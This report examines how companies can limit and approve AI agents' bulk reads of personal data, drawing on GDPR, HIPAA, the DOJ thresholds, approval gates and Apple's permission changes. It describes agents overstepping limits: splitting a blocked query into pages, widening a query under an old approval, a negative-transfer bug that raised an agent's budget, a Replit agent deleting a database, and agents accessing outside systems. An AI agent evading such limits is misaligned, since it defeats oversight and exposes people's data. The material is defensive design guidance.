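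The principle applies to each field of data as well as to the number of people. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, written for an association of privacy professionals, Webber asks whether a procurement agent needs entire litigation files or only a supplier's risk score. Webber argues that companies should make, record and enforce such judgments before they deploy an agent, and recommends written rules on which data the agent may access and when it needs human oversight. This is sensible advice on how to comply, but the GDPR itself doesn't require a person to approve each large read.

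Article 25 requires data protection by default, which means a company's default settings must limit processing to the personal data necessary for each purpose. This requirement covers the amount of data, the extent of the processing, how long the company stores the data and who can access it. For the customer-service agent, a suitable default might be one customer's orders per lookup, with addresses and call notes hidden unless the task needs them. The 40,000-record query would then fail unless someone changed the limit.

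An approval gate is a natural way to control that change, but a company could also lawfully set a hard limit that nobody can lift during a task. Article 25 mentions human intervention once, in a rule that a company must not, by default, make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. This would stop a social network from making new profiles public automatically, but it has little bearing on a file that goes to one manager.

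Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure. Holding every read above 500 records for approval could be appropriate for a retailer, and so could blocking such reads and alerting its security team. A retailer that let its agent export the whole customer table with no limit, approval step or alert would have trouble defending that choice after a breach.

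Article 35 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring approval in advance. If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must assess its effects before it starts and seek the advice of its data-protection officer, if it has one. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the triggers. The retailer's call notes could bring it within this trigger, even though it may not think of itself as holding health data.

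The people who carry out this assessment review a type of processing once, not each query, but they can still do a lot to limit bulk retrieval. They would miss the refund query if they described the agent as a tool for looking up orders. Asking how many records the agent could reach with a single tool call might lead the retailer to set a limit before any manager had a reason to exceed it.

The safest way for the retailer to answer the manager's question under the GDPR would be to start with counts instead of records. If the agent then had to read some call notes, the retailer should remove names and addresses first, record why it needed the notes, and delete its copies after the analysis. If a company has to keep such data longer, Webber suggests documenting the legal reason and setting a clear retention period, often as short as 30 days.

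### The US rule on unusual disclosures

The US health privacy rules apply to "covered entities", mainly health insurers and healthcare providers, so an ordinary retailer isn't covered. But if the retailer also runs pharmacies and the 40,000 records concern prescription refunds, it would have to follow the minimum-necessary standard in 45 CFR 164.514(d). That standard limits the use and disclosure of patients' information to what the purpose reasonably requires (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*).

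The standard separates disclosures into two groups. For those that a pharmacy makes on a "routine and recurring basis", such as sending claims to an insurer, it can adopt a standard protocol that limits what it sends. For all others, it must develop criteria for limiting the information and review each request individually against them. The same division applies when one covered entity requests records from another.

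This is much like an approval gate with standing permission for routine requests. If the pharmacy's agent proposed sending the 40,000 records to an outside analyst for the first time, the pharmacy would have to review the request and limit it to what the analysis needed. It would also have to verify the analyst's identity and authority before sending anything, unless it already knew both. The division is sensible because it saves reviewers' attention for requests nobody has considered before.

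But the individual review applies to disclosures, meaning releases of information outside the organisation. When the manager's agent reads the records for her own analysis, the pharmacy is using them internally. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirms in its guidance on the standard, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, that internal uses do not need case-by-case review. The pharmacy must instead identify which groups of staff need which categories of information, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. If its policy lets customer-service managers see refund records, the regulation doesn't require anyone to review this particular query.

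Those limits apply to members of the workforce, and the regulation has no separate category for AI agents. A pharmacy could treat an agent as having the same access as the person it works for, but it would be a mistake to let the agent open everything a pharmacist can, because an agent reads much faster.

The line between use and disclosure also becomes less clear when the agent's model runs on another company's servers. An outside company that handles patient information for the pharmacy is normally its "business associate", so sending the query's results to the model would probably be a disclosure. Because the agent sends results all day, the disclosure would also be recurring, and the pharmacy could cover it with a standard protocol. The 40,000 records might then go to the outside company without individual review unless the protocol limited their number. A large export that a manager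 repeats every Monday may soon become routine for the same reason.

A pharmacy can rely on the requester's judgment of what is necessary if doing so is reasonable and the requester is of a certain kind. Examples are another covered entity, or a professional at a business associate who states that the request is the minimum necessary. This saves time between organisations that trust each other, but it also means that the review may consist of reading the requester's assurance, which an agent could have drafted. Requests by healthcare providers for treatment are exempt from the minimum necessary standard because a delay could harm the patient.

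The regulation doesn't explicitly require a person to do the individual review. Its drafters presumably assumed in 2000 that a person would do it. A company might now argue that an automated reviewer can apply written criteria to each request, and the text alone does not clearly rule that out.

For the refund analysis, the pharmacy might avoid most of these problems by using a "limited data set". This would leave out direct identifiers such as names, street addresses and phone numbers but could keep towns, refund dates and product codes. The pharmacy could use the data set for its healthcare operations, which may include this kind of analysis, if the recipient signed an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it.

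The standard's one restriction on size is that a covered entity may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. This restriction applies to each patient's record separately, so an agent that copied a diagnosis from each of 40,000 files would not need that justification, although one that copied a single complete file would. The US Justice Department's rules on transfers of bulk data abroad set thresholds based on the number of people, but the health privacy standard has no such threshold.

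## When does retrieval count as bulk?

There is no official threshold for agents, so a company that wants to hold the largest reads for approval has to decide what to count and then set its own. The table below tests six measures, with limits of about 1,000 records or people, 100 megabytes, 100 files or queries, or a tenth of a database.

| What the limit counts | Harmless task it would stop | Harmful read it would miss |
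|---|---|---|
| Records | Listing the stock levels of 5,000 products | Reading call notes about 300 customers' illnesses |
| Distinct people | Collecting 5,000 email addresses for a safety recall | Copying a secret recipe that names nobody |
| Bytes | Opening one long training video | Copying 40,000 names and card numbers, which fit in 2 megabytes |
| Files | Checking 2,000 product photographs for duplicates | Opening one spreadsheet that holds the whole customer table |
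| Queries | Looking up 500 orders for the 500 customers who asked about them | Running the refund query, which is a single request |
| Share of the database | Reading all 12 rows of a table of shop opening hours | Reading 1 per cent of a table of 50 million people |

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026), a paper on a gateway between agents and a company's reporting data, criticises three of these measures. A count of queries ignores the size of the answers. A count of rows makes a one-line total look like little work, even if the database read millions of rows to produce it. A count of bytes depends on how the software encodes the data, so compressing a file would make the same disclosure look smaller.

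For personal data, the number of distinct people is probably the best of the six measures. Reading a customer's name on 40 orders is one disclosure, not 40, and an agent can't lower the count by changing the file format. But a company's trade secrets count as zero under this measure, so they need a rule of their own. An email address also counts the same as a medical history, so a sensible limit has to depend on the type of data as well.

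### The Justice Department's thresholds

US law already defines bulk by number of people, and the definition varies by type of data. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) introduced it in 28 CFR Part 202, effective 8 April 2025, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* still listed it in July 2026. The rule prohibits or restricts certain commercial deals that could give "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, access to Americans' data. It is useful here only as a model for a definition, because it doesn't require anyone to approve an AI agent's queries and wouldn't normally cover the retailer's internal analysis.

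| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of human biological data (epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic) | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise geolocation data | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
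| Covered personal identifiers, such as device IDs linked to email addresses | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. If the refund records showed customers' card payments, which are financial data, the records of 40,000 customers would exceed the threshold of 10,000 and count as bulk, although a plain mailing list of the same customers would not. Removing the names would not change this, because the rule also counts anonymised and encrypted data, on the grounds that a foreign government may still be able to identify the people.

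The Department of Justice set these numbers in proportion to the sensitivity of each type of data, and says it could not justify anything more precise than an order of magnitude. It asked the public for evidence but mostly received suggested numbers, and it learned little more when it contacted the people who sent them. A retailer choosing between 500 and 700 records probably won't find a better basis for its decision.

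Purpose also matters under the rule. *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor*, a National Law Review article for fashion companies, explains that data a seller passes on to complete an online purchase are exempt until someone reuses them for marketing or analytics. Like a registered purpose, that distinction would separate the agent's order lookups from the refund query.

### Fifty pages of 900 records

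Suppose the retailer sets a limit of 1,000 records per request. Many servers return long results in pages, and the retailer's server returns 900 records per page. An agent that asks for 50 pages receives 45,000 records, more than the refund query would have returned. The manager never sees an approval prompt because no single page reaches the limit.

An agent can split up a large retrieval without being malicious. If the software refuses a request for 40,000 records, a model trying to finish its task may well request smaller pages, as a programmer normally would with an oversized result. Lowering the limit to 100 records wouldn't help much. The agent would need 450 pages instead of 50, which is still easy to automate, while staff with ordinary requests for 150 records would now have to wait for approval.

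The Justice Department's rule avoids this problem by adding up all the deals between the same US party and the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months. One commenter objected that a bank could cross the threshold for financial data by making two transfers a month, each covering only 450 people. If every transfer covered different people, the total after a year would be 10,800. The department was right to keep the 12-month period, because the recipient ends up with the same data whether it arrives in one delivery or in 24.

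### A cumulative limit

A company can apply the same idea to an agent by keeping a running total of the people whose data the agent has read. Each person counts once, with a weight that reflects the sensitivity of the data. The total, E, is:

E = Σ w(p), over every distinct person p whose data the agent has read in the past T hours

The term w(p) is the weight of the most sensitive type of data that the agent has read about person p. Before each query, the software calculates what E would be afterwards. If E would exceed a limit, L, the software holds the query until someone approves it.

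The Justice Department's thresholds are a starting point for the weights. Dividing 100,000 by each threshold gives a weight of 1 for identifiers, 10 for health or financial data, 100 for biometric or location data, and 1,000 for genomic data. Suppose the retailer adopts these weights, counts contact details as identifiers and order histories as financial data, and sets L at 20,000 points over 24 hours.

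A page with 900 customers' order histories now scores 9,000 points. The agent can read two pages, for 18,000 points, but the software holds the third because it would bring the total to 27,000. By then the agent has read 1,800 customers' histories instead of 45,000. If the pages contained only contact details, each would score 900 points and the software would stop the agent at the 23rd page. The refund query would score 400,000 points, so the software would hold it immediately. If the manager instead asked for monthly counts and then had the agent read the notes on 200 refunds of one product, the notes would score at most 2,000 points and need no approval.

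Reading the same data about the 900 customers again uses no points, so an agent can retry after an error without reducing its allowance. If it read their addresses in the morning and their order histories in the afternoon, each customer's weight would rise from 1 to 10, and the afternoon's reading would use 8,100 points.

The formula accounts poorly for how much is retrieved about each customer. One purchase and ten years of purchases both count as 10 points per customer, although the ten years reveal far more. Wu addresses this by counting individual facts, roughly the separate values in a table. In one example, a query that returns two fields for each of three rows uses six facts from the results budget, and repeating the query uses no more. Counting facts is more exact, but the software has to track every value it releases, and a manager would find "six facts" harder to judge than "three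 people".

The length of the window matters as much as the limit. A total that resets at midnight would let an agent read up to the limit at 11.55 pm and again ten minutes later, so the window should roll forward continuously. An agent could still read 1,900 customers' histories a day, staying below 20,000 points, and collect 57,000 in 30 days. A second limit over a longer period would catch that, but legitimate work could also reach it. An agent that serves 300 different customers a day would read 75,000 customers' records over 250 working days. The retailer could avoid most of this problem by not counting lookups for a customer who has signed in and asked about her own order, much as the Justice Department exempts data that a seller needs to complete a purchase.

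### What the software has to know

The running total works only if it carries over between sessions and includes any agents that help the first one. If every session starts at zero, the agent gets a new allowance whenever someone restarts it. Ten cooperating agents with 20,000 points each could read ten times as much as the company intended.

The Justice Department's rule has this gap because its thresholds apply to each US company separately. Fifty companies could each give the same buyer genomic data on 99 people, and the buyer would have data on 4,950 people without any deal counting as bulk. The department used this example to explain why it would not raise its thresholds. A company can track the total its own agents retrieve more easily, because it can count all their reads in one place.

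Wu's gateway does this with a shared ledger. A person approves a task with a fixed budget, and every agent working on the task draws on it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that splits the budget instead. An agent that passes work to another must give up part of its own allowance, so the two can't spend the same allowance twice. Concordat's budgets cover tool calls, dollars and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but a company could split an allowance of points in the same way. It would need to avoid a flaw in an early version of Concordat, which accepted negative amounts and so let an agent increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version.

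A shared ledger counts distinct people better than separate allowances do. If two agents with separate allowances read the same customer's record, it counts against both allowances, while a shared ledger counts the customer only once. The ledger must also keep its count long enough. Wu's ledger resets with each newly approved task, so the total over a month depends on how many tasks people approve.

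The ledger also needs a stable identity for each agent. An agent that uses an employee's login has no identity of its own, and one that gets a new identity after every restart appears in the ledger as a new agent with no earlier retrievals. A company could reduce both problems by also keeping a total for the person who gave the instructions. If a manager started ten agents in an afternoon, everything they retrieved would count towards her limit.

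Finally, the software has to determine how many people a query will return before the agent receives the answer. It can ask the database to count the matching customers first, but this means running nearly the same query twice. Databases also produce quick estimates, but these can be badly wrong, and an outside service such as an email provider may offer no count at all. Wu lets the query run but withholds the result until the software has counted it, which gives an exact figure. In tests on a single machine, queries through the gateway used 22 to 144 times the resources of direct ones. The gateway works on fixed copies of reporting data and accepted only 55 per cent of 40 new test queries that language models had written. Counting people instead of facts would probably use fewer resources, because the software would record only a customer number and a weight.

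### Large scans with small answers

The database has to read all 40,000 records to produce the monthly refund counts, so a limit on the records a query reads would block them, but a limit on what the agent receives would not.

Wu sets separate budgets for the two quantities, so an agent that asks for one total over a huge table uses up its allowance for source data. That makes sense if the company is worried about what totals reveal, since a national sales figure can be a trade secret. For customers' privacy, the size of the group behind each total matters more. The average refund across 900 customers reveals almost nothing about any of them, but the average salary in a department with one employee is that employee's salary. The retailer could allow totals that cover, for example, 20 or more people without counting them against the agent's allowance, and treat totals for smaller groups as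 individual records.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent an agent from working out individual values by comparing answers. If the agent asks for the total salary of 50 employees and then of 49 of them, the difference is the omitted employee's salary. It can also ask a series of yes-or-no questions that halve the range each time. Seventeen such questions are enough to find a salary below £131,072 to the nearest pound. Wu points out that 64 questions can recover any value that a computer stores in 64 bits, and the gateway's default budget allows all 64. A refusal can also reveal information, because the agent can infer from it that the answer contained more new facts than its remaining budget allowed.

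A limit on the number of queries is useful here, even though query count is a poor measure of volume. The refund question needs only a few totals, so an agent that requests 60 totals about the same small group deserves attention. The FBI's rule on batch queries also depended on the number of searches.

### Small retrievals that matter more

Some records are dangerous in any quantity. For example, a customer may have told the retailer's support staff that a former partner is looking for her. Her new address is one record about one person, and it scores only one point under the formula. A note containing a database password scores zero, but it could let an agent read everything else.

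The Justice Department's rule ordinarily sets a threshold of 1,000 devices for location data, but it has no threshold for "government-related data". This category covers precise locations inside listed government sites, and sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff. To show what a small set of location data can reveal, the department cites WIRED journalists who bought phone data from a US broker. The data included signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons.

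A company therefore needs a list of records that always require approval, alongside its cumulative limit. The list might include passwords, protected addresses, legal advice and the files of named executives. Labels such as "confidential" are a poor substitute because companies designed them for people who open a few documents at a time. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer document that a salesperson is allowed to open but that may be unsuitable for an agent with access to prices in thousands of other customers' records. The list would also not trigger approval when an agent pieces a secret together from unremarkable documents. Narrower permissions are better protection against that.

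### Fixed numbers or an open standard

A regulator could put numbers like the Justice Department's into a rule for agents, or it could require approval for "atypical" access, as Singapore's framework suggests, and leave companies to decide what that means.

Fixed numbers are much easier to apply. An engineer can write one into the software and test it, and an investigator can compare it with the log after a breach. But a fixed number draws an arbitrary line between 10,000 people and 10,001, and anyone who knows the number can stay just below it. One commenter on the Justice Department's rule predicted that sophisticated actors would find ways around any threshold. A cumulative limit makes evasion harder, but an agent can still read right up to it.

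Thresholds set in regulations also become outdated. Another commenter worried that new discoveries, particularly from AI models, might change how much risk the government should accept. The Department of Justice replied that it would monitor technology and could change the thresholds through further rulemaking. The first rulemaking took ten months, from the advance notice in March 2024 to the final rule in January 2025, and agents may change a good deal in that time.

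An open standard adapts without new legislation, and it can cover retrievals that a numeric threshold would miss, such as an order-lookup agent suddenly reading legal files. But "atypical" is judged against past behaviour, which can drift. If an agent's reads grew by 5 per cent a week, no single week would look unusual, yet after a year it would be reading more than 12 times as much. An open standard is also harder to enforce. After a breach, the regulator would have to reconstruct the agent's normal behaviour from the company's own logs, and the company would have an incentive to describe the export as routine.

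Regulators would probably do better to require each company to set its own thresholds by type of data, write down its reasons and review them on a schedule. The company could use unusual access as a second trigger. This would give investigators something definite to check without imposing the same threshold on a hospital and a shoe shop. Mayer Brown similarly advises companies to keep redefining the access an agent needs and to make sure their contracts with AI providers allow it.

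Companies might set very high limits. A regulator could check for this by asking the retailer to run its proposed limit over last month's queries and report how many reads would have required approval, and which ones. The limit is too low or counts the wrong thing if it would have stopped 200 ordinary order lookups, and it is too high if it would have let the refund query through.

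## How does an approval gate work in a deployed agent?

The retailer could build its approval gate into the harness or into the server in front of the customer database. The server is safer because it receives queries from every agent, including any that an employee installed without telling the IT department. An agent with a database password could still bypass the server, so only the server should have one.

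Approval steps are already common in agent products. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 widely used products as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause for a person's approval. They relied on public documentation, so they may have missed some features.

### The refund query at the gate

When the manager asks why refunds have risen, the agent writes its query for 40,000 customer records and the harness sends it to the server. The server stores the query instead of passing it straight to the database. It also records the identities of the agent and the manager and where the results would go, then replies that the request is pending.

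The gate then estimates what the query would return. It counts the matching customers and checks a list for the kind of data each column holds. Someone at the retailer must prepare that list in advance, because the name "notes" doesn't show that a column contains customers' illnesses.

Next, the gate applies a rule. Under the cumulative limit described earlier, the query scores 400,000 points against a limit of 20,000, so the gate holds it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells tools for building such gates, and its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed rules for this step. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could follow instructions in that text and rate a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can depend on the time of day, the origin of the request and any recent anomalies, so a retailer could have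 its security team, instead of the manager, review a large export requested at 3 am.

The reviewer now gets a request. AWS advises companies to save the full context, including the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the possible consequences, before notifying her, and to highlight the main factors. For the refund query, the notice could be one line: "40,000 customers' names, addresses, order histories and call notes, to a file on the shared drive." She could then open the full context.

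Some tools make it hard to show an approver the most important figure, the number of customers a query covers. Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, can pause before an action and send the action's name and inputs to the company's application, where a person can confirm or refuse it. The refund query's inputs don't include the number of customers. In another mode, the service passes the whole call to the application, which can count the records, change the query or reject it. A retailer would need this second mode, or its own gate, to show the manager that number.

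The reviewer can approve or refuse the agent's action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets a reviewer edit an action before approving it. If the reviewer edits a query, the gate should count the results again, because the new query may return a different number.

The gate records whatever the reviewer decides. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and when the notice went out and the reviewer answered it. If she approves, the gate runs its stored copy of the query once and marks the approval as used.

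### If the query changes or nobody answers

Suppose the gate instead returned "approved" to the agent and let it send the query again. The manager has agreed to release refund dates and product codes. The query fails because somebody has renamed a column, so the agent requests every column. The new query runs under the old approval, and the agent receives addresses and call notes that nobody agreed to release.

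Running the stored copy of the approved query prevents the agent from changing it after approval. If the agent has to resend the query, the gate can compare its hash with that of the approved version. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. The gate should hold any query whose hash doesn't match.

CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, has a looser version of this check. In IMDA's example, a developer has given lasting approval to a command that fetches documentation from a website. If the agent later uses a similar command that also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval. This is more convenient than requiring an exact match, but the software has to detect that the new command is suspicious.

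An unchanged query can also return different data. A query for all refunds since January covers more customers on Monday than it did when the manager approved it on Friday. The gate can recount the customers just before it runs the query, and stop if there are more than the number she saw. It should also check that she and the agent still have permission. If she left the company over the weekend, her approval should lapse. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes agents whose access tokens keep working for hours after a company revokes the permission behind them.

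AWS warns that an agent can wait indefinitely if no reviewer responds. It recommends setting a time limit, then asking a second or more senior reviewer, and finally using a safe fallback, which is normally to block the action. On one Amazon service, an agent that stops responding to status checks while it waits for a reviewer also loses its session after 15 minutes, so AWS advises running the wait in the background.

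Blocking the refund query does the retailer little harm, since the manager can ask again in the morning or use counts instead. Approving the query automatically when the time ran out would be much worse, because anyone who wanted the data could send the request while the reviewers were asleep. Blocking is more harmful in a hospital, where an agent may need many patients' records to trace a contaminated drug. A hospital therefore needs a reviewer on duty at night or a narrow emergency rule written in advance.

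### A question, a plan or a query

Wang and colleagues compare approval steps on six design dimensions: what the person approves, how finely the software divides the work, what makes it pause, which answers the person can give, how it limits the number of prompts, and how much it shows about the action. For bulk retrieval, what the person approves matters most because it determines whether anyone sees the figure of 40,000 before the agent has the records.

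| What the manager approves | What she sees | How long it lasts | What can go unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal, such as finding out why refunds have risen | Her own question | Until the agent finishes | Every query the agent writes |
| A plan, such as counting refunds and then reading call notes | A list of steps | Until the agent completes the plan or changes it | The size and fields of each query, unless the plan states them |
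| A single query | The number of customers, the fields and the destination | One run | What the agent does with the results |
| A standing permission, such as "always allow refund queries" | A general description | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Every later query that fits the description |

In an example from ITPro, someone asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent chooses an analysis, writes database queries and may fetch market data from an outside system. The person has approved the question but not each step the agent took to answer it. In the same way, after the manager types one sentence, the retailer's agent might count refunds by month, read the call notes for the worst month, and then match those customers with their loyalty-card purchases, all without the manager seeing any of the queries.

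Steps that are acceptable separately can also be harmful together. ITPro describes an agent with permission to read customer records and to write to a marketing platform. When it moves a customer's data from one to the other, it creates a new use of the data that nobody explicitly consented to. A gate that checks only the read would miss this, so the approval request should include the destination.

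Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of Stormly, tells ITPro that a consent prompt at every intermediate step would make agents "almost pointless". He would rather keep the agent within a clearly defined boundary and ensure that the company can reconstruct how it got from the question to the answer. He is right about most steps, since an agent that runs ten small counts doesn't need approval for each one. But reconstructing how data was disclosed doesn't undo the disclosure, so the boundary has to limit how much the agent may read.

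A good plan can set that limit. The manager could approve a plan to count refunds by product and then read the notes, with names removed, on up to 200 refunds of one product. The gate would compare each query with those terms and require her approval again only if the agent went beyond them. A plan that said only "analyse customer feedback" would repeat her request without limiting what the agent could retrieve.

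Few products work this way. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code, but most of the products that Wang and colleagues studied ask for approval of individual commands. These prompts also tend to contain the least information. Wang and colleagues report that the standard prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, gives almost no context, while Claude Code shows the text of the command. A programmer may be able to judge that text, but the retailer's manager probably couldn't.

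Other products reduce the number of prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can work freely, and asking only when it needs something outside. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut the prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. Exporting a customer table from outside the sandbox triggers a prompt, but if a developer has copied the table into the sandbox for testing, the agent can read all of it without asking. The records may still leave the company if the agent's model runs elsewhere.

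### Limits on standing permissions

Many products let users avoid repeated prompts by clicking something like "always allow", and each click adds to what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found that few products show users how much they have allowed in total, and say that users rarely narrow a permission once they have widened it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave it too much access during a development task. Misuse of read access could be harder to notice than a deletion, because an agent could copy a database for months without removing any data.

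AWS accepts standing permissions for routine work, provided each one covers a specific command, form of input or resource, and the company can audit and revoke it. Riskier operations should either be ineligible for standing permissions or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS also advises against wildcard permissions, which approve every future operation of a given type whatever the inputs, because they remove human oversight of those operations.

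The manager could therefore give her agent permission for the next 30 days to count refunds by month and product, without names. She has examined what the agent will receive, and only the figures will change in later counts. Permission to run any query on the customer database would be a wildcard, which would let the refund query run without a prompt.

AWS's baseline lets all read-only operations run without approval, so a retailer that followed it wouldn't even need a wildcard. The baseline requires one reviewer for low-risk changes to data and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It is only a starting point, and AWS also tells companies to consider which resource an action affects and how often the agent makes requests. A retailer could use that advice to put large reads in a higher tier. If it copied the baseline unchanged, its agent could read all 40,000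 records without approval, and the retailer might still believe it had followed good practice.

### CodeBuddy's read-only backup

CodeBuddy can similarly read files and list folders without approval by default. It needs the user's approval to edit a file, and that approval lasts for the session. It also needs approval to make a network request or run a shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system. Approval of a shell command can be permanent for that command or project.

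By default, whether CodeBuddy needs approval depends on the tool it uses, regardless of the data involved. It could open a spreadsheet of 40,000 customers in the project folder without asking, but it would need approval to run a shell command that printed today's date. Users and organisations can change these defaults, and IMDA's case study recommends stricter approval for projects with access to sensitive data.

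Tencent adds plain-language explanations to complicated shell commands. The example in the case study is a bulk read, a command that would back up an entire database. According to the explanation, the agent will make a full copy, compress it and save it in a backup folder under the day's date, and the computer will ask for the database's root password, which gives complete control over the database. The explanation ends with an assurance that the original database will not change, because this is "a read-only operation".

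That explanation is accurate about the original database and addresses a developer's most likely worry, that the command might damage it. The user also learns that there will be a second copy and where it will be. But the explanation omits how many people's records the copy will hold, what those records contain, who can open the backup folder, and when anyone will delete the file. The copy may also be easier to steal than the original, because anyone who can read the folder can read an unencrypted backup, while a database can check permissions for each query and hide certain columns.

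Developers have good reasons to make backups, and most people who received this request would probably be right to approve it. But "read-only" describes only the effect on the database, and people could easily take it to mean that the whole operation is safe. Tencent could fix this by adding: "The file will contain the names, addresses and order histories of 40,000 customers, and everyone with access to the backup folder will be able to open it."

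### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

Apple is adding copying warnings to Full Disk Access, a permission that many desktop agents use. It lets a Mac app read every file, including emails, messages, browsing history and backups. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, explains that Apple created it for exceptional cases such as backup software, and that an app can't grant it to itself. The user turns it on in the system settings, and the app can then read everything without asking again.

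Agents have made Full Disk Access, a standing permission, much more consequential. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released an optional feature that lets the ChatGPT app for Mac read, write and send a user's text messages. The feature requires Full Disk Access. A month later, the columnist Jason Aten noticed that Meta's Muse app could read his messages, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta argued that he must have granted it, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. On 2 October, Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access, but it gave no details or release date.

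*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new steps for granting an app full disk access in a test version that Apple released in mid-November. When a user adds an app, the default is now to choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn the access on, and enter a password. Engadget reports that one of the items to confirm is "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data", where the word "export" would be more informative to a CodeBuddy user than "read-only".

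The change applies only to new requests, so permissions that users have already granted stay in force, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid explains in *macOS 27.3, il Full Disk Access diventa selettivo su Mac* that to replace an app's full access with access to a few folders, a user has to remove the app from the list and add it again. Tsai, who develops Mac software, notes that an app still can't tell the system which folders it needs, so users have to work that out themselves.

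Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that an app could use his data but not damage it. He is less worried about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the network. Blocking network access is a sound precaution for a file organiser, but it would disable an agent whose model runs on a remote server.

Apple's new screens also only let a user decide which folders an agent may open. An agent with access to a folder of 10,000 documents can copy them all without another prompt. For apps that control other apps, though, users can choose between being asked every time and letting the app act without a new prompt, TecnoAndroid reports. macOS 27.3 was in its third public beta at the start of December, and TecnoAndroid expected the final release that month (*macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*).

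### The Medicare portal

An approval gate protects another organisation's data only if the agent's action reaches the gate. In September 2026, Australian authorities confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had also written files to an internal server. At the time, it was believed not to have accessed any personal information, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*.

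Help Net Security doesn't report how the agent got in or whether OpenAI required approval for any of its actions. But a gate at OpenAI could have protected the portal only if the agent's requests to outside websites passed through it and it was set to hold them. A limit on reads from OpenAI's own databases would not have protected the portal. A gate that held only changes to data, as AWS's baseline suggests, would have let the agent open the non-public files. Even a reviewer who saw the request might not have known that a file on an Australian government website was supposed to be private.

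The portal's operators had no control over those rules, but they could protect their own server. The obvious protection is to require a login for non-public files. They could also hold large downloads until one of their staff approved them. These measures apply to every visitor, including agents whose operators have no approval gate.

A company can also leave safeguards out when it tests a model. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies said the evaluations ran without some of the safeguards in their deployed products. An approval gate in a product therefore does not protect outsiders from the same model when it is tested without the gate.

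The retailer could have the same problem inside its own network. If it saves a nightly copy of the customer table to a shared drive, an agent that can read the drive can collect all 40,000 records without querying the database. Before relying on its gate, the retailer should find every copy and delete it, restrict access to it or put it behind the same approval rule.

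## Do people examine what they are asked to approve?

Suppose the retailer has dealt with the stray copies, and the manager now sees the number of customers on the screen when she is asked to approve the refund query. The approval step protects those customers only if she reads the number and is willing to refuse. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice when an AI agent asks for too many records. The best evidence comes from programmers, who answer agents' approval prompts all day, and from a few experiments in which ordinary users supervised simulated assistants. It suggests that people often approve what they should refuse, although the most striking figures come from a company that sells an alternative to human approval.

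### What a 93 per cent approval rate can show

By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, but it doesn't explain which users or how many prompts Anthropic counted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

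A high approval rate does not show that programmers click without looking, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine, such as running a set of tests, and a careful programmer would approve it. If three requests in every hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent.

The approval rate, A, depends on three quantities:

A = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

The approval rate does not show how many bad requests a reviewer catches, because she may also refuse sound ones, for example when she would like the agent to try another method. Suppose she ought to refuse 1 per cent of requests. If she catches all of these and refuses about 6 per cent of the sound requests, she is an excellent safeguard and her approval rate is 93 per cent. If she catches none of them and refuses about 7 per cent of the sound requests, her approval rate is the same, but she is useless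 as a safeguard. The override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers refuse or change, has the same weakness.

An approval rate also leaves out actions that nobody had to approve. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If the 97 per cent covers only prompts that people answered, the share of all actions that went ahead was higher.

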